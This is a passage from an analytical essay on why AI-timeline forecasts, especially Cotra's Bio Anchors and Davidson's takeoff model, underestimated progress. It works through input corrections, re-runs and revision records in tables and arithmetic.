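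One of Cotra's inputs does look arbitrary. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about her estimate that machine-learning algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020, so they would have led to almost the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. Yet even at her slow rate of improvement, 1.3x a year, algorithms become about 190 times more efficient in 20 years, a gain of 2.3 orders of magnitude, which is more than the full width of her range.

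However, an arbitrary input wasn't necessarily chosen to produce a preferred date. The reference points might have made the date too early or too late. Cotra knew of only two studies that tried to measure algorithmic progress, so she had little evidence to choose from. She was also open about having lowered the rate, and raising it by as much instead would have given about 2.2 times a year, still well below 3. Her 2022 revision came before ChatGPT, when opinion outside the field had not yet shifted much.

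The tournament is a useful comparison because its participants weren't defending a model. Hadshar put their answers into Epoch's Direct Approach only afterward. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organizers asked the superforecasters directly, their answer was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the direct question defined transformative AI by its effect on world economic growth. Still, people who choose inputs to support a conclusion don't usually choose ones that contradict it by so much. The superforecasters' inputs were too slow even though nobody had adjusted them to produce a particular date.

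A more general reluctance to sound extreme could still have lowered both the inputs and the direct answers. The experts' cost forecasts started much higher and fell during group discussion. Social pressure or arguments that seemed good at the time might have lowered them.

Better evidence would have to come from how modelers choose their inputs. A published spreadsheet such as Cotra's contains the final inputs but not the ones its author tried first. Dated drafts could show whether a change that made the forecast date earlier was soon followed by another that made it later. Modelers could also ask different people to choose each input without seeing the model's forecast, then compare the resulting forecast with their own.

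The AI Futures Project has taken a step in this direction. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased" toward their existing views when they chose inputs in August 2026. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw a simplified model's results before setting some of his inputs. They then adjusted the results openly. For example, Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Readers can see and reverse such an adjustment, which they can't do when a modeler has built the same caution into the inputs.

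The project's dates have also moved by years in both directions, which would be odd if its members were protecting a conclusion. The available evidence supports the criticism that some Bio Anchors inputs were poorly grounded, but it doesn't establish that Cotra chose them to reach an acceptable date.

### Are the known cases just the dramatic ones?

The ten cases in the table can't show what share of ranges failed, because people write about forecasts that failed badly. If forecasters gave 50 well-calibrated 90% ranges, about five outcomes would fall outside them, and an article about only those five would make the forecasters look incompetent. Articles from 2026 are also likely to pick examples of fast progress, because readers are trying to understand it.

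Some sources do report their successes. Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated AI, but three of his own five formal forecasts were inside his ranges or on track to be. Of the informal numbers he published in March 2025, he judged about three to be on track and three or four to be too slow. He also correctly expected the methods behind recent progress to keep working and most of the economy to continue as normal. However, he chose which forecasts to discuss, so this mixed record may not be representative.

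Organizers can avoid this problem by fixing the questions in advance, so that accurate forecasts are counted along with the misses. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts of test scores were fairly good. A list of famous surprises would have included the two forecasts that were too low and probably left out the rest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's results for all 38 resolved questions in the tournament show that forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies, which makes their AI forecasts look less exceptional. Machines removed about 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Those forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, larger errors than the elevenfold one on training costs. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost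 $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Selection therefore probably exaggerates how often AI forecasts failed and how unusual their failures were. It can't easily explain why AI forecasts erred toward slow progress, because the full set of resolved questions shows the same error. But that set contains only a few results about AI, and they share a cause. Most of the tournament's 172 questions are still open, and the next large group resolves in 2030.

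## What happened to the arrival dates when the inputs were corrected?

With corrected inputs, both Cotra's and Davidson's models put the arrival date around 2030, ten to twenty years earlier than before. Multiplying out Cotra's growth rates suggests that the error in algorithmic efficiency affected her date the most. But when John Crox re-ran Davidson's model in 2025, lowering the computation needed for full automation moved the date more than all the new growth rates together.

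### From yearly growth to a date

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = orders of magnitude still needed / log₁₀(yearly growth)

The largest training run of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range for transformative AI was around 10^35, twelve orders of magnitude more. Her growth rates for spending, hardware performance per dollar and algorithms multiply to

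1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4

Epoch's figures for the same three quantities, plus the growing length of training runs, multiply to

1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7

Twelve orders of magnitude take about 32 years at the first rate, which puts arrival in 2052, the median in Cotra's report. At the second rate they take about 12 years, which puts arrival in 2032.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the total of 10.7 but says that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year. Their own factors don't support that number. It matches Epoch's growth rate for physical computation (1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5), so Alexander may have copied it from the wrong place. Crox puts the original growth rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5. Growth of 3.6 times a year would cross the twelve orders of magnitude by about 2042, which would make the forecast's error look only half as large.

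If training runs stop getting longer after 2026, as they eventually must, the corrected date moves from 2032 to 2033.

The rate of algorithmic progress is a bigger uncertainty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, and a rate of 4 gives an arrival date of 2030. Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1 gives 2034, and Ho's best guess of 10, which includes post-training, gives 2028. MIRI's estimate of 60 would give an even earlier date, but Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that dropping two data points lowers the average slope behind it from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year (58-fold to 44-fold growth). He thought one model, Grok 3, probably caused the change, and he preferred the median, which such outliers affect less.

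### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

Crox started from the default settings of the online version of Davidson's model, which put full automation of the economy in 2040. He made two changes and tested them separately and together.

The first change was to the growth rates. Epoch's data showed physical computation growing four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency tripling, so effective compute was growing about 12 times a year. Davidson's model doesn't take the growth of efficiency as a direct input. It takes the growth of research effort and a "returns" parameter of 1.25, which means that each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox left the returns alone and had effort grow 2.4 times a year, because

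2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

He also raised the growth in the share of the world's chips used for training, but not the growth of chip production, which hadn't yet sped up. With these changes, the model's date for full automation was late 2034.

The second change was to the computation required. Davidson had assumed that full automation would need 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He had also estimated that going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, two to reach 20% and four more to reach 100%. Crox used that second estimate to replace the first. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which left about 5.3 orders of magnitude:

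10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32

The new requirement was almost four orders of magnitude lower than Davidson's. With the old growth rates, it moved full automation to 2032.

| Settings | Full automation | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's defaults | 2040 | – |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 | 5 |
| New requirement only | 2032 | 8 |
| Both | late 2028 | 11 |

The two separate effects add up to more than the combined effect, because a lower requirement saves fewer years when growth is fast. Each change therefore accounts for more years if it is made first. The requirement has the larger effect in either order. It accounts for eight years if changed first and six if changed second, compared with five and about three for the growth rates.

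The automation estimate is also the less certain of the two. Crox called it debatable and the new growth rates uncontroversial. He relied on interviews with AI researchers and on METR's tests, in which the best systems of late 2024 did about as well as human researchers given four hours. The exact percentage isn't critical, though. If automation rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute up to 20%, guessing 1% instead of 10% changes the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly a year and a half at the new growth rate.

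Crox's headline date of 2030, about a year later than the combined result, is the average of three scenarios. In the aggressive one, growth continues unchanged and AI can automate everything by the end of 2026. In the central one, growth in computation and algorithms slows modestly because data centers become too expensive, and full automation comes in 2027 or 2028. In the conservative one, growth in both slows sharply and full automation comes in about 2035.

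Epoch's growth rates alone only bring the date in Davidson's model to 2034. The rest of the change comes mainly from Crox's own estimate of what AI could already do, although Astral Codex Ten says Crox got the result by putting Epoch's numbers into the model.

### The tournament's inputs in two models

Hadshar did the reverse experiment, replacing two models' inputs with the slower ones from the 2022 tournament. This delayed the median arrival date in Epoch's Direct Approach from 2036 to 2065 or 2052, and lowered the chance of transformative AI by later dates. Hadshar averaged five runs for each set of inputs.

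| Chance of transformative AI by | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The superforecasters' inputs take 32 percentage points off the chance of arrival by 2050, but only 14 off the chance by 2100. With Epoch's inputs, the chance rises by only 10 points between 2050 and 2100. By then, most of the remaining doubt is probably about whether the required computation is extremely large, which faster growth in the next few years can't resolve. The growth inputs therefore affect the median date much more than the long-run probability.

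The superforecasters' inputs had a larger effect in Cotra's model. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the computation required and found that the median arrival date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The median was about 2065 with the fastest ends of the superforecasters' ranges and after 2100 with the slowest ends.

The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. They expected the computation needed on ImageNet to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra's halving times were 2 to 3.5 years, but their slower forecasts for hardware prices and spending outweighed this. Hadshar also tested a halving time of 2.7 years, to allow for Cotra's view that general abilities improve more slowly than narrow ones, and the results hardly changed. This suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't determine the date on its own.

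### How Cotra and Hobbhahn revised Bio Anchors

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was 2040. Two years earlier she had given 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The change for 2036 multiplies the odds by

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

so what she had learned since 2020 would have to be three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

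Her most important reason was that she had lowered the threshold for what AI would need to be able to do. In 2020 she had imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research. For example, if researchers needed ten more years to learn how to train an AI scientist, automated AI developers that first sped up the field tenfold would reduce that to one year.

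The lower bar also reduced the amount of training Cotra thought necessary. Her anchors depend on an "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. This is about a second for a language model predicting the next word, but might be hours or more for a model learning to master new skills, and the compute needed for training rises in proportion. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently. She now thought a coding model trained on short horizons could transform AI research without that ability, and gave more weight to the possibility that making language models larger would be enough.

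Her other reasons included cheaper hardware, faster progress on some tests than forecasters had expected, and the prospect that profits and AI's own help would speed up research. She did not list a faster historical rate of algorithmic progress, even though a reader asked whether she still assumed a halving time of about 2.5 years when newer data suggested one year. So most of her ten-year revision did not come from the input that Alexander blames.

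The Chinchilla scaling law pushed Cotra's date later, even though it showed how to reach a given quality with less compute, by training a smaller model on more text. Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain and then asked how much data a model of that size needed. The scaling law raised that amount, which raised her estimate of the compute needed for training. Commenters on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that a more efficient method should never make the date later. The problem came from the structure of her forecasting model, and a better value for any single input wouldn't have removed it.

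Hobbhahn re-ran Cotra's code in the same year with several inputs changed. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives these results.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, years | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
| Doubling time of computation per dollar, years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
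| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Weight on the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

The third row has a larger effect than it seems to. In Cotra's model, the data needed grows with the AI model's size to the power 0.8, so total training computation grows with size to the power 1.8. Making the AI model smaller by 1.5 orders of magnitude therefore reduces training computation by 2.7 orders of magnitude, which moves the arrival date about seven years earlier at Cotra's growth rate. That is almost half of the 16 years between her median and Hobbhahn's best guess.

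Only one of Hobbhahn's changes, slower hardware improvement, moved the arrival date later, and he soon withdrew it. He had measured chips by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, while developers were switching to lower-precision formats in which chips improved faster. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too slow, and his median was 2030 or earlier.

### One bad input or a weak foundation?

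Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound and that one bad input ruined its forecast. He writes that correcting only the input for algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. He is less worried about the computation required. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the result. He admits that this may have been luck.

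Yudkowsky's defenders consider the estimate of required computation the weak part of Cotra's forecast. One of her anchors was all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, more than 90% of it in nematode worms. Critics argue that a method that produces such a number can't be trusted to produce the others, and that an estimate isn't reliable just because it lies between two absurd ones. Yudkowsky himself objected to the same input, arguing that a new approach to AI would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. He also mentioned "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 median did.

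Kokotajlo accepts the framework but makes a similar objection. He says the median becomes about 2030 if he keeps Cotra's other inputs and changes only the distribution for the required computation to one he finds reasonable. A critic replied that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, the user's intuition must be determining the date. Kokotajlo answered that changing the inputs had shifted his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition still played a central role.

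Cotra's report estimated when one particular route to transformative AI would become affordable, and somebody might find a cheaper route first. The date can therefore be read as a soft upper limit, which an earlier arrival wouldn't refute. That defense is only partial, because Cotra also thought some considerations pointed toward later dates, and she treated the result as a rough central estimate.

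The next table changes one input at a time to show how much of the shift in dates each side's explanation accounts for. It starts from Cotra's growth rates and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. It has two columns of dates because Cotra also capped total algorithmic improvement at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. The cap was three for the medium-horizon anchor, which is the one nearest the middle of her distribution.

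| Change | Date without a limit on algorithms | Date with a limit of three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 2055 |
| Hardware per dollar, 1.3 to 1.4 | 2050 | 2051 |
| Spending, 1.4 to 1.7 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Longer runs, 1.5 | 2042 | 2042 |
| Algorithms, 1.3 to 3.0 | 2036 | 2055 |
| All four growth rates | 2032 | 2036 |
| Requirement, three orders of magnitude lower | 2044 | 2044 |
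| Requirement, eight orders of magnitude lower | 2031 | 2031 |

Alexander is right about the growth rates if algorithmic progress has no limit. In that case, correcting the growth rate for algorithms alone removes 16 of the 20 years. With the limit in place, the same correction does not change the arrival date, because algorithms reach their maximum before that date at either rate. The correction means they reach it in about 6 years instead of 26, but physical computation still has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude.

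Hadshar's results suggest that the limit had a strong effect in Cotra's actual model. Multiplying the superforecasters' growth rates gives an arrival date of about 2060 without a limit and about 2102 with one, and the model gave about 2090. This is only a rough check because the actual model has several anchors with different limits and starting values, but the result fits Hadshar's other finding that slowing algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

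So Cotra would have had to correct both the rate at which efficiency improves and the limit on its total improvement, which now looks wrong too. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, it has already improved about 730-fold, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. That is nearly all the improvement Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor for the rest of the century.

Kokotajlo's change is much larger than any single correction to the growth rates. To reach 2030 by changing only the compute requirement, he has to lower it by about eight orders of magnitude, from 10^35 to around 10^27 FLOP. That is a little below Cotra's estimate for the "lifetime" anchor (the computation a human brain does while growing up), which she gave only 5% of the weight. But the model's anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so a change of this size isn't absurd.

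How much each error matters depends on the other. Each order of magnitude in the requirement adds 2.7 years to the forecast at Cotra's growth rate and one year at the corrected rate. The medians for the short and long training horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 19 years at Cotra's rate and 7 at the corrected rate. Alexander writes that the choice between those horizons barely registers on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Correcting the growth rate also matters less when the requirement is low. With four orders of magnitude to go, it moves the date by 7 years instead of 20.

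The actual arrival date would help settle the dispute. GPT-6 Astra's training run used nearly 10^27 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for six years, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is almost seven orders of magnitude above the starting point, in line with the corrected growth rate. If Cotra's requirement was right, about five orders of magnitude remain and the date is still around 2032.

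If transformative AI arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts suggest it might, the requirement was too high by about four orders of magnitude. The growth estimate would still have been the larger error. In the version without a limit, correcting only growth gives an arrival date of 2032, five years late, while correcting only the requirement gives 2041, fourteen years late. An arrival in 2027 could also mean that AI had itself helped speed up growth, in which case the requirement was closer to correct than it seems.

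This favors Alexander for Bio Anchors, if the limit on algorithms counts as part of the same mistake. Crox's re-run favors the critics for Davidson's model, where the requirement was the more important input. The results probably differ because Davidson's model already speeds up growth once AI becomes useful, so a faster starting rate adds less. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP was even higher than the middle of Cotra's range.

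### Which revisions held up?

Forecasters have revised their models by replacing a value, widening a range, changing the model's structure or updating on a schedule. Many revisions combined several of these changes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each.

| Revision | What changed | Next outcome or estimate | Inside the new range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | replaced several values, range became narrower | no arrival by early December 2026 | open |
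| Hobbhahn, 2022, hardware | replaced a single value | hardware improved faster | no range |
| Hypermind, 2022 | repeated the previous year's questions | MATH and MMLU scores | one inside, one outside |
| Epoch AI, 2024, training text | new method, wider range | on course for full use in about 2029 | yes, so far |
| Crox, 2025, company revenue | new scenario, growth of 3 to 10 times in 2025 | almost 5 times | yes |
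| AI Futures Project, December 2025 to August 2026 | new structure, then regular updates | AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 | probably not |

A corrected input can also turn out to be wrong. Hobbhahn replaced Cotra's hardware rate with a worse one. Cotra's 1.3 for algorithms was replaced with 3, which is much closer to current estimates, though several of them are already higher than 3. Crox's assumed slowdown in the growth of computing power has held up better. He expected growth of about 3.25 times a year between GPT-4 and the models of 2025, while the largest known training run grew about 2.7 times a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. He later conceded that data centers would cost more than his scenarios assumed.

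Progress doesn't necessarily slow when inputs do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be considerably faster, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research.

Wider ranges have the better record, though only one case tests them clearly. Epoch widened its range for the year when training text would run out from about two years to six, and the current trend is well inside the new range. Part of that success is automatic, since a wider range is easier to hit. Cotra narrowed her range. Her probability of arrival rose from 10% to 60% over 32 years in her 2020 forecast, and over 24 years in her 2022 forecast. The 2022 forecast would still fit an arrival in 2027 better, because it gave a 10% chance by about 2026. That would put 2027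 just inside an 80% range, whereas the 2020 range began in the early 2030s.

Changing a model's structure can correct errors that changing its input values cannot, such as the assumption that made Chinchilla push Cotra's date later, but it also adds untested inputs. When Davidson added the feedback from AI to research, the median moved about ten years earlier, but he kept a slow rate of algorithmic progress and a very high requirement. The AI Futures Project treated the same feedback more carefully in its restructured model of December 2025, but its forecast of how much AI would help with research probably proved wrong within a year.

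Regular updates didn't prevent that miss, but they limited how long the error lasted. The August forecast stood for three months, while Cotra's 2020 inputs stood for two years and other people kept using them after that. Forecasters who update often can also overreact to short-term changes. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* adjusted the scenario to the pace observed so far, which put the takeoff to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November the same forecasters expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027.
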